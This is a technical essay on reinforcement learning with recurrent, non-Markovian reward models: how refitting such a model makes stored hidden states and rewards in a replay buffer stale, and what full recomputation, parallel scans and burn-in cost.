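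### The reward model as part of the agent's input

A non-Markovian reward is difficult for the agent because its state leaves out $h$. Early and colleagues therefore give the reward model a second job. At every step it sends the agent a reward and also its own hidden state, which they join to the environment state. The policy and the critic receive this *augmented state* $(s, h)$. Given $(s_t, h_t)$ and $a_t$, the update rule determines $h_{t+1}$ and the reward follows, so nothing earlier matters and the problem is Markovian again. (The paper pairs $s_t$ with the newer $h_{t+1}$. That works if the update doesn't need the action, as in Key, where it depends only on position.)

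This all happens in a wrapper around the environment, so the learning algorithm needs no changes. Early and colleagues trained DQN on the four navigation tasks and SAC on Lunar Lander, then scored the agents with the oracle. Agents that received true rewards but no hidden state did poorly. Among the learned models, the one with the skip connection produced the best agents, which came closest to those that received the oracle's rewards and hidden state. On Lunar Lander, its agents earned up to about 200 points for hovering, while agents trained with the other two models almost never hovered.

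On Timer and Lunar Lander, these agents even beat those with the oracle's hidden state. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden states are easier to use and that, for Lunar Lander, the learned reward guides the agent better. For instance, it is higher in the upper half of the hover zone, where the lander is less likely to drop out. The scale of the inputs may also have mattered. These are the only two tasks where the oracle's hidden state is a count, which goes up to 100 in Timer and 50 in Lunar Lander, while an LSTM's outputs lie between −1 and 1. If the agents received the raw counts, their networks had to handle one input far larger than the rest. How well an agent learns seems to depend on how the history is encoded, as well as on the information the encoding contains.

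The augmented state is complete only if it contains all of the LSTM's memory, which is the pair $h = (z, c)$. Manuals often use "hidden state" for $z$ alone, and 1Cademy's *Inputs and Outputs of LSTM Cells* describes $c$ as never exposed outside the unit. Early and colleagues write that the agent receives the "post-update hidden state", which in standard usage means just $z$, so the agent's state could be incomplete. For example, an LSTM could store whether the agent has the key in $c$ and open its output gate only in the treasure zone. Every reward would be correct, because the reward depends on the key only there, but on the way to the treasure the agent's input would be the same with and without the key. The training loss doesn't rule this out, but it didn't happen in the best Key model with a skip connection, whose two-number hidden states fell into separate groups for key and no key.

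Early and colleagues trained each reward model before the agent and kept it fixed while the agent learned. They left repeated rounds of reward learning and agent training to future work. No transition in their buffers went stale, so they did not test what happens when refitting the reward model changes the hidden state.

Their labels were also numeric returns from an oracle, whereas preference-based learning would use human comparisons. Returns contain more information and determine the additive constant in the reward, which comparisons of equally long clips do not. Short clips can also be hard to compare, because a judge who sees only the last 50 steps of a Key episode may not know whether the agent has the key. The clip would have to start early enough to show this, and the reward model would have to process the trajectory from the beginning to have the right hidden state when the clip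 starts.

### What a refit invalidates

Suppose an experimenter does refit such a model during policy training, as PEBBLE does with its Markovian one. The replay buffer then holds transitions of the form

$$(s,\; h,\; a,\; r,\; s',\; h').$$

| Stored item | Where it comes from | After a refit, Markovian model | After a refit, stateful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$, $a$, $s'$ | Environment and policy | Valid | Valid |
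| $r$ | Reward model | Stale | Stale |
| $h$, $h'$ | Reward model | Not stored | Stale |

A *stale hidden state* is a stored $h$ or $h'$ that the reward model computed with earlier weights. It does a different kind of damage from a stale reward, as the Bellman target shows (leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness):

$$Q(s,h,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma\, Q(s',h',a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s',h')$$

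A stale $r$ puts the wrong reward into the target. A stale $h'$ makes both the critic's value estimate and the policy's choice of $a'$ apply to the wrong situation. A stale $h$ assigns the target to the wrong input, so the critic may learn something true about having the key but associate it with values of $h$ that now represent not having it.

The usual relabeling step, which Zhao and colleagues also use, replaces only the rewards. With a wrapper like Early and colleagues', the learning algorithm stores $(s, h)$ as one state vector. Code that overwrites the reward field leaves $h$ unchanged, even though $h$ also came from the reward model.

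Agents with their own recurrent memory have a similar problem. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) uses the term "state-staleness" for stored memory vectors that become less accurate as the network's weights change. An agent's weights change with every gradient step, but a reward model's change only in feedback sessions. The reward model's stored hidden states therefore all go out of date at once, and recomputing all of them after each refit would keep them exact until the next one.

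The reward model's memory goes stale because the model learns it, and a memory with fixed rules doesn't have this problem. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) also trains agents on tasks where order matters, such as collecting a key, a sword from a locked chest and a shield before defeating a dragon. It tracks progress with a hand-specified *automaton*, a small diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. The automaton also replaces the human judge, ranking trajectories higher when they complete more subgoals in the right order. The reward model learns from these preferences and takes the environment state, the automaton's stage $q$ and the action as input.

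In one version of the method, Alinejad and colleagues update the reward model repeatedly while the agent learns. Each update can change the reward for a given $(s, q, a)$ but not $q$, because the automaton's rules stay fixed. A buffer of such transitions would need only new rewards, which could be computed one transition at a time, as in PEBBLE. However, someone has to write down the stages in advance, which is hardly possible when the hidden state is a person's mood or a judge's sense of when a gymnastic move is finished.

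### Identical rewards, wrong inputs

Relabeling rewards can fail completely even when no reward has changed. If we reverse the sign of all the weights that produce one LSTM unit's new content $\tilde c$, the unit's cell value has the opposite sign at every step, and so does its output, since $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$. (A non-zero starting value must be reversed too.) If we also reverse every weight that reads this output, both in the reward layers and inside the LSTM, the two reversals cancel, and all the gates, other units and rewards stay exactly the same. The weight from the unit's output to its own new content is reversed twice, so it doesn't change.

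The flip does not change the reward model's predictions, but it changes what the unit's output means for the policy. Suppose the output was −0.8 without the key and +0.8 with it, and the policy had learned to go to the key zone at −0.8 and to the treasure at +0.8. After the flip, each episode starts at +0.8, so the policy goes straight to the treasure without the key and waits there, earning nothing.

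The buffer is now inconsistent as well. Suppose it holds nine copies of each situation from before the flip and one from after it, all at the same spot in the treasure zone:

| Unit's output | Before the flip | After the flip | Average reward in the buffer | Correct reward now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | Key, reward 1 | No key, reward 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| −0.8 | No key, reward 0 | Key, reward 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

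Every stored reward already matches what the current model gives for that step of that trajectory, so relabeling can't correct the averages, even though they are nearly the reverse of the truth.

An implementation might feed the stored hidden states to the new reward layers to avoid rereading whole trajectories, but this makes things worse. A stored +0.8 means "no key" to the new layers, so they would change the reward of every genuine success in the buffer from 1 to 0 and assign 1 to the visits without a key.

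Recomputing $h$, $h'$ and $r$ for every stored trajectory repairs the buffer but not the policy and critic. Their weights still fit the old signs, so the agent has to relearn a task whose rewards never changed. A Markovian reward model can't cause this problem, because refitting it never alters the environment state that the policy receives. After an exact sign flip, the experimenter could correct the policy and critic by negating the matching input weights. A real refit changes the hidden state in less orderly ways, and there is no simple correction for those.

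An ordinary refit is unlikely to flip a unit exactly. If training continues from the existing weights in small steps, a unit that stores the key would have to pass through a stage where it stores nothing, which would raise the loss. Fitting the model from scratch is riskier because reversing signs and swapping units gives eight equivalent versions of a two-unit LSTM, and more than $10^{100}$ of a 64-unit one, which all fit the training data equally well. Early and colleagues also found that training from many starting weights on Lunar Lander never got past a poor solution, which is another reason not to start again at every session. Continued training can still stretch, shift or rearrange the hidden states by smaller amounts, and no one has measured how far they move.

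The agent could instead have its own memory. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a 2022 system by Abramson and colleagues that uses memory in both the policy and the reward model. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the agent's memory together with its policy to maximise total reward, which worked better on a range of tasks than training the memory to predict what comes next. Refitting the reward model can't disrupt such an agent's inputs. But the agent has to learn on its own that the key is worth remembering, and if it learns from a replay buffer, the memory states stored there go stale as it trains. The rewards in the buffer still depend on the reward model's hidden state.

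### One early step, eighty later rewards

Flipping a unit doesn't change the rewards, but a refit is meant to. When the reward model has memory, a small correction can change the rewards on many later steps. Suppose the first version of the model counts the key as collected once the agent goes below a height of 0.32, and a refit corrects this limit to 0.30. In one stored episode, the agent dips to 0.31 at step 12, turns round, reaches the treasure at step 20 and stays there for the remaining 80 steps. The first version gives a reward of 1 on each of those 80 steps, while the second gives none because the agent never went low enough to collect the key.

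At a discount factor of 0.99, the return from step 12 falls by

$$0.99^{8} \times \frac{1-0.99^{80}}{1-0.99} \approx 51.$$

In a Markovian model, the same adjustment would change rewards only for steps in the strip between 0.30 and 0.32. Here the step in the strip has reward 0 under both versions, and all the reward changes occur at the other end of the square. The hidden states after step 12 also change.

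The effect can also be gradual, because the stored hidden state accumulates the small error from each charging step. In Charger, a refit might lower the model's estimate of the charge gained per step by 10%. After 25 steps of charging, the estimated charge would be 0.45 instead of 0.5, so the reward for each later step in the treasure zone would be 0.05 lower.

Early and colleagues found a failure of this kind in their best Key model. When they placed an agent in the treasure zone without the key and left it there, the hidden state slowly drifted into the region that represented having the key. They suspect this happened because the training data deliberately included trajectories that reached the treasure with the key, but probably few that stayed long in the treasure zone without it. The model may therefore have learned that a long stay there implies having the key. An agent could exploit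 this by going straight to the treasure and waiting.

Repeated feedback sessions should correct this sort of error. Once the agent starts waiting without the key, its trajectories get labels of 0, and a refit on them should stop the drift. If the drift began 30 steps into an 80-step wait, the correction removes 50 rewards from that episode and changes the corresponding hidden states. The refits that a stateful reward model most needs may therefore make the most data stale.

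A model that uses only a fixed window of recent steps would limit how far such a change can spread, but once the pickup left the window, the model would have no record of the key. With an LSTM, a stored transition from the middle of the wait shows no sign of a problem, because its position is far from the key zone and its stored hidden state still indicates that the agent has the key. To compute the right reward, the new model has to process the episode again from the first step.

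## What it costs to recompute whole trajectories

Refitting a reward model with memory requires processing every stored episode again from its first step. Early and colleagues kept their reward models fixed while the agent learned, so they don't report how much computation this takes. The figures below are calculated for an example buffer, except where a named paper measured them.

### The procedure after a refit

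Let `F` be the new model's rule for updating its hidden state, `R` its reward function and `h0` its starting state.

```
for each stored episode:
    h = h0
    for t = 0, 1, ..., T-1:
        h_next = F(h, s[t], a[t])         # update the memory first
        r_new  = R(s[t], a[t], h_next)    # then compute the reward
        in transition t, overwrite h, r and h' with h, r_new and h_next
        h = h_next
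```

A refit doesn't change the stored states and actions, but it can change the starting hidden state, which the model learns in Early and colleagues' formulation. If it does, code that resets to the old starting vector gets the hidden states wrong from the first step.

The inner loop has to run in order, but episodes are independent, so a GPU can process step 0 of every episode at once, then step 1, and so on. With 400 episodes of 1,000 steps, that makes 1,000 stages of 400 transitions each.

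Only the hidden state update has to wait for the previous step. Martin and Cundy (2017) point out in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* that a recurrent network doesn't need the hidden state to multiply each step's input by the input weights, so one large multiplication can cover all the steps in advance. Once the hidden states are ready, the reward layers can also run on all the steps at once.

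A non-Markovian reward model need not require more arithmetic per step than a Markovian one. On Walker, with 30 input numbers, an LSTM with 64 units takes about 24,000 multiplications per step, while one of PEBBLE's reward networks takes about 139,000. The difficulty is that the LSTM's steps must run in order, and a trajectory has many of them. Gonzalez (2026), in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, notes that a long chain of steps that each need little computation leaves most of a modern graphics processor's roughly 10,000 cores idle.

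### Recomputing once or for every batch

This example uses a buffer of 400 episodes of 1,000 steps each, batches of 1,024 transitions, and 20,000 gradient steps between refits. Lee and colleagues' settings would produce a buffer of this size after 20 intervals. $T$ is the episode length, and $N$, $B$ and $U$ are as before.

| Cost for one reward network | Markovian model | Stateful model |
|---|---|---|
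| Evaluations to relabel everything once | $N$ = 400,000 | $N$ = 400,000 |
| Sequential stages for this | 1, if memory allows | $T$ = 1,000 |
| Evaluations per batch at sampling time | $B$ = 1,024 | $B(T+1)/2$ ≈ 512,500 |
| Evaluations at sampling time, whole interval | $UB$ ≈ 20 million | $UB(T+1)/2$ ≈ 10 billion |
| Sequential stages at sampling time, whole interval | $U$ = 20,000 | about $UT$ = 20 million |

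The two models need the same number of evaluations to relabel the whole buffer. The stateful model needs more when the algorithm computes rewards as it draws each batch, because finding the reward of a transition at step 700 requires running through the 699 steps before it. A randomly drawn transition takes about 500 recurrent steps on average, so a single batch takes more steps than relabeling the entire buffer.

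If each stage takes a tenth of a millisecond, relabeling everything takes a tenth of a second. Rebuilding the memory for every batch adds 2,000 seconds, more than half an hour, to each interval.

Sharing work within a batch reduces the computation, but not enough. With 1,024 draws from 400 episodes, many draws come from the same episode, so the model could run each episode once, up to the latest step drawn. That would still take about 256,000 recurrent steps per batch, or 5 billion over the interval.

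Sampling-time rewards also need a larger buffer before they take fewer evaluations than full relabeling. The threshold rises from $UB$ transitions to about $UB/2$ *episodes*, or 10 million in this example. If the discriminator in the earlier imitation-learning example had memory, sampling-time rewards would take about 50 billion recurrent steps instead of 100 million evaluations, while full relabeling would still take 500 million.

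Caching by version number, as described for PEBBLE, makes sampling-time computation practical again if the cache covers whole episodes. The first draw from an episode after a refit then updates all of that episode's rewards and hidden states. In the example, the first batch draws from about 369 of the 400 episodes, so caching takes almost as much computation as a full relabel. It saves more when the buffer is large enough that many episodes aren't drawn before the next refit.

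A reward model can also avoid long prefixes by reading only a fixed window of recent steps. *PrefMMT* (2024) describes a transformer-based model that computes each reward from a sliding window of past transitions. With a window of 100 steps, the model reads about 102,000 transitions per batch instead of 512,500, and it can process all the windows in parallel. But relabeling the whole buffer takes 40 million reads instead of 400,000 if the model processes each overlapping window separately. Such a model also can't use anything that happened before the window.

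At this scale, refitting the reward model probably takes more compute than relabeling. Suppose the model learns from 1,400 comparisons of 50-step clips, drawn from anywhere in an episode. It has to run from the start of the episode to the end of each clip, about 525 steps on average. One pass over the comparisons then takes about 1.5 million recurrent steps, plus the backward pass, and fitting takes many passes. Early and colleagues' timings are consistent with this, although their models learned from return labels. For the four navigation tasks, training a reward model took up to two hours, while training an agent for 400 episodes took 8 to 12 minutes.

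### Storing episodes in order

A Markovian model can relabel transitions in any order, so the buffer needn't record which episode they came from. A stateful model needs them in order, with episode boundaries marked. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) describes a suitable layout that stores transitions in one flat list and records where each episode ends. SAC can still draw single transitions from this list at random.

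Storing the hidden states takes extra memory. A Walker transition has 55 numbers, so 400,000 transitions take up 88 megabytes at four bytes per number. An LSTM with 64 units has a hidden state of 128 numbers across its two vectors, and storing $h$ and $h'$ with every transition adds 410 megabytes. The $h'$ of one step is the $h$ of the next, so a buffer that stores each hidden state once adds only half as much. The two-unit LSTMs that Early and colleagues used would add almost nothing.

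Training in several copies of the environment at once causes another problem, because transitions from different copies arrive interleaved. In *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids*, Morad, Lu and colleagues (2024) find it easiest to keep a separate list of transitions for each copy when episodes may be incomplete.

### When the start of an episode is missing

A full replay buffer usually overwrites its oldest transitions one at a time. Once the start of an episode has been overwritten, the model can't correctly recompute the hidden states for the rest of that episode.

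Suppose the agent in the Key task picked up the key at step 12, reached the treasure at step 20 and stayed there for the remaining 80 steps. If the buffer has overwritten the first 15 steps, the new model starts at step 15 with no record of the pickup and gives no reward for any of those 80 steps.

The damage is limited if the agent also receives the recomputed hidden state. The stored transitions then show an agent at the treasure with no key and no reward, which is correct for the task because the key doesn't affect how the agent moves. The buffer has still lost 80 examples of success. An agent that doesn't receive the hidden state sees only that standing at the treasure earned no reward. A learned model may also give unreliable rewards because it was never trained on episodes that start in the middle.

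With one environment, the buffer contains at most one such episode. That episode has about 500 transitions on average, or 0.1% of the example buffer. Morad and colleagues avoid the problem by deleting the whole oldest episode when the buffer is full, which leaves space for at most about one episode unused.

Losing the start of an episode does more harm in the comparison data. If a judge preferred a clip because the agent had the key, but the record of the pickup is gone, the next refit trains the reward model to favor waiting at the treasure without the key. The comparison dataset therefore has to keep its own copy of each clip's episode, from the start of the episode to the end of the clip, even after the replay buffer has deleted that episode.

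### When a refit interrupts an episode

Lee and colleagues schedule feedback sessions by step count, every 2,400 or 4,800 steps on Meta-World. If episodes there last 500 steps, a session after 2,400 steps falls 400 steps into the fifth episode. The agent's current hidden state then comes from the old model and can't be used reliably with the new one.

Running the new model through those 400 steps before the agent acts again corrects the rewards and hidden states. But the hidden state, which summarizes the robot's history, is part of the policy's input, and it may change completely from one step to the next even though the robot barely moves. In the earlier example of a flipped LSTM unit, an agent on its way to the key would suddenly turn towards the treasure.

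The procedure recomputes the hidden states on both sides of the jump, so the jump does not appear in the buffer. The agent chose its earlier actions based on the old hidden states, but an off-policy algorithm can still learn from those actions.

Waiting for the episode to end before switching to the new model avoids re-running the current episode. With 1,000-step episodes and 20,000 steps between refits, the delay is at most 5% of the interval. When many environments run at once, their episodes may end at different times, so some would have to be re-run anyway. Waiting prevents the jump only within an episode, and the policy still has to start the next one with hidden states it hasn't learned to use.

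Each refit also changes the values the critic is converging to, because it replaces the rule that updates the recurrent memory. Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, prove that Q-learning with a recurrent memory converges when there are finitely many states and the agent explores with a fixed policy. Their proof keeps the update rule fixed, and the values Q-learning reaches depend on that rule.

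### Ensembles, priorities and multi-step returns

PEBBLE averages the rewards of three networks. If all three are recurrent, each has its own hidden state, and relabeling the example buffer takes 1.2 million recurrent steps. The networks can run in parallel, so relabeling still takes only 1,000 sequential stages.

The three hidden states can't be averaged like the rewards, because one network may store the key in its first unit and another in its second, with the opposite sign. An agent trained on the average reward therefore needs all three as input. With 64 units each, that adds 384 numbers to Walker's 24, and the agent's networks have to learn which of them matter. Giving the agent the reward and hidden state of just one network keeps the input small but loses the benefit of averaging. One shared LSTM with three sets of reward layers also needs only one hidden state, but the three rewards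 then share any mistakes in the memory.

Some algorithms store other quantities that depend on the reward, such as the priorities in prioritised replay. Each transition's priority is based on how far the critic's estimate was from its target, and the algorithm draws transitions with large errors more often. After a refit, the stored errors are still based on old rewards and old hidden states. Recomputing them all requires evaluating the critic on 400,000 transitions, about 2% of the number it processes between refits. PEBBLE draws its batches uniformly, so it has no priorities to recompute.

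Multi-step returns add up several rewards before relying on the critic. If the buffer stores these sums, one changed reward affects several of them. When the correction in the earlier example removes the reward from the last 80 steps of a Key episode, 84 five-step sums change. Working backwards through the episode gives all the new sums in one pass. Morad and colleagues used a method called a *parallel scan* to compute discounted returns about a thousand times faster than a standard loop. The same method can shorten the chain of memory updates.

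### Shortening the chain with a parallel scan

A scan works when a few numbers can summarise any stretch of steps, however long. This is true of a linear memory, where

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

and $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the current input but not on the memory. If one step changes $h$ to $Ah+b$, and the next multiplies the result by $C$ and adds $d$, the two together have the same form as a single step:

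$$C(Ah+b)+d = (CA)\,h + (Cb+d).$$

The pair $(CA,\; Cb+d)$ summarises both steps.

The exact memory for the Key task is linear in this sense. Outside the key zone the hidden state doesn't change, so $A=1$ and $b=0$. Inside the zone it becomes 1 whatever it was before, so $A=0$ and $b=1$. One processor can summarise the second half of an episode while another works on the first. The summary $(A,b)$ is $(0,1)$ if the second half includes a visit to the key zone and $(1,0)$ otherwise.

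The algorithm combines neighbouring steps into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, then works back down to fill in the hidden state at every step. Gonzalez illustrates both passes with a sequence of eight steps. For 1,000 steps, each pass takes about ten rounds, so the algorithm needs about 20 sequential rounds instead of 1,000.

The total work doesn't fall. Martin and Cundy compare the costs for a memory of $n$ units, each with its own coefficient. Running through $T$ steps in order takes about $2nT$ operations. On $p$ processors, a scan takes time proportional to

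$$6n\left(\frac{T}{p} + \log_2 p\right).$$

Multiplying by $p$ gives at least $6nT$ operations in total, three times as many as before. *PaPi* (2026) also notes that a scan performs more operations than a sequential run, though many of them can run at the same time. A scan therefore doesn't make it practical to rebuild the memory for every batch, which would still require at least 10 billion recurrent steps per interval.

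If every unit can influence every other, $A_t$ is a full matrix, and combining two steps means multiplying two matrices. According to *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025), the amount of computation then grows with the cube of the number of units. With 64 units, that is about 262,000 multiplications, compared with 64 if each unit has its own coefficient.

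A scan may bring little benefit for full relabeling, because 400 episodes already provide plenty of work to run in parallel. Martin and Cundy compared a scan with running the same linear memory one step at a time. With a single sequence and 32 units, the scan was about a fifth as fast for 256 steps, three times as fast for 4,096 steps and 42 times as fast for 65,536. They also trained complete networks on batches totaling 65,536 steps. For one simple type of network, the scan was slightly slower with 256 sequences of 256 steps and only 1.4 times as fast with 16 sequences of 4,096. These measurements are from 2017 hardware, but they suggest that a scan is most useful for a few very long episodes.

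Scans can also handle episodes of different lengths without padding. In *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023) give each step a flag indicating whether it starts an episode. When the algorithm combines two stretches and the second begins a new episode, it discards the first. The scan can then process the whole buffer as one sequence of 400,000 steps. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) describes a version that can start from a nonzero hidden state, which a learned starting state requires.

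The memory doesn't have to be linear, as Morad and colleagues stress. The steps just need to give the same result however they are grouped, and the summaries need to stay small. In the Charger task, each step in the charging zone changes the charge from $h$ to $\min(h+0.02,\,1)$, which isn't linear because of the cap. But any series of these steps has the form $\min(h+a,\,c)$, so the two numbers $a$ and $c$ are enough to summarise it.

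### Scans for an LSTM

An LSTM like Early and colleagues' has no such summary. Its cell update is linear if the gates are known, but the gates depend on the previous output. Martin and Cundy replaced the previous output in the gates with a second, linear memory computed from the inputs alone, so a scan can compute both memories. They trained this version 5 to 10 times faster than a standard LSTM.

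Another approach keeps the nonlinear update and uses Newton's method. It guesses all the hidden states, linearizes the update around each guess, solves the resulting linear recurrence with a scan, and repeats until the guesses stop changing. After a small refit, the stale hidden states in the buffer might make a good first guess.

In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) needed only three repetitions for their modified LSTMs and GRUs (a GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM). Their method was up to 665 times faster than a naive step-by-step run. Each unit's memory in these networks depends only on that unit's own past, which keeps the linear approximations small. For a standard LSTM with 64 units, the approximation at each step is a matrix of about 16,000 numbers. Storing these matrices for the example buffer would take 26 gigabytes, so the work would have to be split into smaller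 groups of episodes.

Newton's method is fast only if the memory is stable, meaning that small differences in the hidden state fade over time. Gonzalez shows that the number of repetitions then grows only with the logarithm of the episode length, while unstable memories need too many for the method to be worthwhile. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports speed-ups of about ten times for ordinary GRUs, but only with random weights. A reward model that has to remember a key for hundreds of steps can't let the key's effect on the hidden state fade, so it may need more repetitions.

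Switching to a linear memory can also limit what the reward model learns. Danieli and colleagues tested single-layer networks on whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Their LSTM was right every time, while Mamba2, a widely used linear model, was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. Push Switch, one of Early and colleagues' toy problems, needs the same kind of memory, because each press flips a hidden switch that determines whether later items earn a reward. Mamba2 can't represent this flip because its coefficients are always positive. Danieli and colleagues attribute the failure to linearity, but the flip from $h$ to $1-h$ is itself linear in the sense used here, with $A=-1$ and $b=1$. A linear reward model that allows negative coefficients could track the switch and still use a scan.

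## Cheaper substitutes for full recomputation

Most of the evidence on handling stale hidden states comes from recurrent agents, not recurrent reward models. An agent's stored states become stale for the same reason, because the network's weights change, but this happens gradually with each gradient step rather than all at once. The agent also trains on these stale states, so its network can learn to tolerate them. A reward model doesn't learn this tolerance because it trains on comparisons instead.

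Fully recomputing the example buffer takes only about a tenth of a second per refit. A substitute is therefore mainly useful when the reward model processes images, refits are very frequent, the buffer has lost the start of some episodes, or the policy can't handle an input whose meaning changes every session.

### Where to start the memory

A recurrent agent that learns from a replay buffer usually trains on short sequences, and it needs a hidden state for the first step of each one. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues (2019) compared several ways to get this state while developing an agent called R2D2.

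The simplest substitute is a *zero start state*, where the network begins every sequence with a hidden state of zeros, as if the episode had just started. With a *stored state*, it begins from the hidden state the agent had when it collected the data. *Burn-in* runs the current network over some preceding steps and trains only on the steps that follow. The final version of R2D2 uses 40 steps for burn-in and the next 80 for training. Burn-in can start from zeros or from a stored state.

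To see how much the choice matters, Kapturowski and colleagues gave the same network two different hidden states at the same step and compared the Q-values that came out:

$$\Delta Q = \frac{\lVert q(\hat h_{t+i};\hat\theta) - q(h_{t+i};\hat\theta)\rVert_2}{\big|\max_{a,j}\, q_a(\hat h_{t+j};\hat\theta)\big|}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the current set of weights, $q$ is the list of Q-values, one per action, $\hat h$ is the hidden state used in training, and $h$ is the hidden state the agent had when it acted. If the two hidden states give Q-values of (10, 9) and (10.3, 9.4), the distance between the lists is 0.5. Dividing by the largest Q-value in the first list, 10, gives a $\Delta Q$ of 5%. Both terms use the same weights, so ordinary learning progress doesn't count as a discrepancy.

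They measured this at the first and last trained step of each sequence, on several first-person tasks in simulated 3D worlds. A zero start state gave the largest discrepancies, which shrank by the end of the sequence but stayed well above those of the stored state. Burn-in from zeros helped at the start of the sequence but made little difference at the end. Stored states reduced the discrepancy more than burn-in did and improved performance more consistently, and combining the two methods worked best. Kapturowski and colleagues suspect that burn-in helps by preventing some destructive updates caused by very inaccurate outputs in the first few steps after a start from zeros.

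The measure's weakness is that its reference, the hidden state $h$, comes from older weights and so is stale too. If training starts from a stored state without burn-in, $\hat h$ and $h$ are identical at the first step, so the discrepancy there is zero however stale the state is. A better reference would be the hidden state that the current network reaches when it processes the episode from the beginning. This is easy to compute for a reward model. After a refit, an experimenter could recompute the rewards for 20 episodes exactly and compare them with those from a method that uses less compute. By the earlier error bound, a difference of up to 0.01 per reward can shift the values by up to 1 at a discount factor of 0.99.

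### What burn-in can repair

Suppose a burn-in begins from a hidden state with an error $e$, and each step of the new model's update rule multiplies the error by $\rho$. After $l$ steps, the remaining error is

$$\rho^{\,l} e.$$

After 40 steps, 1.5% of the initial error remains if $\rho$ is 0.9, but 67% remains if $\rho$ is 0.99. Burn-in therefore works well for a memory that fades quickly, but such a memory carries little information from earlier steps anyway. A unit that remembers the key for the rest of the episode must have a $\rho$ close to 1, so burn-in hardly corrects it.

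In the Key episode, the agent picks up the key at step 12 and stands in the treasure zone from step 20. To compute the reward at step 70, a 40-step burn-in begins at step 30. If the burn-in starts from zeros, the model has no record of the pickup and gives 0 instead of 1. If it starts from the stored state, the model gives 1 as long as the refit has roughly preserved the meaning of the hidden state. If the refit has reversed the sign of the unit that stores the key, the stored state now means "no key", and the burn-in carries that error forward to step 70.

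A stored hidden state is the better starting point when each refit continues from the existing weights, as in PEBBLE, and changes them only moderately. If each refit starts from scratch, the old hidden states have no meaning in the new network. Zeros are then the better choice, since the network was at least trained from that starting state.

Burn-in doesn't save a reward model much computation, because R2D2 applies it every time it draws a batch. With batches of 1,024 separate transitions, a burn-in of 40 steps takes about 42,000 recurrent steps per batch. That is a twelfth of the steps needed to start from the beginning of each episode. But 20,000 batches take 840 million steps, about 2,100 times as many as recomputing the whole buffer once.

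Using burn-in once per refit makes more sense. If we cut each episode into blocks of 80 steps and start each block 40 steps early, all the blocks can run in parallel. The number of recurrent steps rises by about half, to 590,000, but the number of sequential stages falls from 1,000 to 120. In the example, this cuts the time from a tenth of a second to about a hundredth, which is hardly worth the added error, though it might be for episodes of 100,000 steps.

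Stored states are more useful for episodes that have lost their beginning. If the buffer has overwritten the first 15 steps of the Key episode, recomputation cannot recover the pickup. The hidden state stored at step 15 still encodes it, but in the old model's representation. Starting the new model from that state preserves the 80 rewards if the refit changed the model only slightly.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues used the same kind of buffer, which stores each sequence with a burn-in history and the hidden state at the start of that history. They got good performance with only one copy of the agent collecting data, whereas R2D2 uses many at once. They didn't test the burn-in history and the stored hidden state separately.

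### When staleness does little harm

It may be possible to leave the hidden states as they are. PPO reuses each batch for several passes, updating the weights as it goes, so by the later passes the hidden states saved during collection are slightly out of date. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2022) tested whether refreshing them helps. In one task, Mortar Mayhem, the agent has to memorise a list of moves and then carry them out, and in another it has to remember a series of dances.

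Recomputing the hidden states and advantages on every other pass slightly improved results in both tasks. Pleines and colleagues thought this probably wasn't worth an extra forward pass over all the data. They suggested that staleness may be less of a problem with fresh on-policy data than with a replay buffer, and noted that Ndousse got more promising results from refreshing in 2020.

The test was also mild, so it provides little evidence about what happens when an algorithm relies on stored hidden states throughout. With eight minibatches per pass and four passes, no hidden state in Mortar Mayhem was more than 31 updates old. The training sequences in both tasks were whole episodes, so the network rebuilt its memory from the first step, with its current weights, at every update. A stored hidden state should have mattered only when a batch began partway through an episode.

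*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that do use a replay buffer. Using gradients to adjust the stored hidden states during training made little difference compared with leaving them stale. The experiments also started the target network from the hidden state stored for the main network, although the two networks have different weights.

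The newest measurement comes from *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes training a language model for long software tasks. Some of the model's layers use attention, which reads saved information about every earlier token, and others compress the past into a recurrent state, as an LSTM does. The experimenters ran 32,000 tokens of text through the model, saved its memory and had a version ten updates newer continue from that memory. They then measured how much the newer version's predictions differed from those it made with memory it had computed itself.

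| What was stale | Divergence of predictions ($\times 10^{-4}$) |
|---|---|
| Attention memory only | 3.78 |
| Recurrent state only | 3.46 |
| Both | 7.21 |

The effects are small and roughly additive. When everything was stale, the divergence was 5.7 times what numerical error alone produces. A recurrent state was no more fragile than an attention memory, even though it had been updated 32,000 times with the old weights.

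*Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) tests whether a new version of a language model can use the previous version's attention memory without correction, in models including DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reuse was more reliable in models that were better at retrieving information from their context, which suggests that tolerance for outdated memory depends on the network as well as on the size of the update.

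None of these changes closely resembles a feedback session. Ten updates in the later training of a large language model usually move its weights very little. A reward model may go through a hundred or more updates in one session, on new comparisons chosen because the old model was unsure about them. The agents in the other studies could also adapt to their stale states by training on them. The 20-episode check is most useful when the error is uncertain like this, because it measures the error for the particular reward model and refit.

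### Storing encodings that never change

Another approach is to split the network into a fixed part, whose outputs the buffer can store permanently, and a part that keeps learning. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, Clark, Evers and Hare (2025) present RISE, which does this for agents that learn from images.

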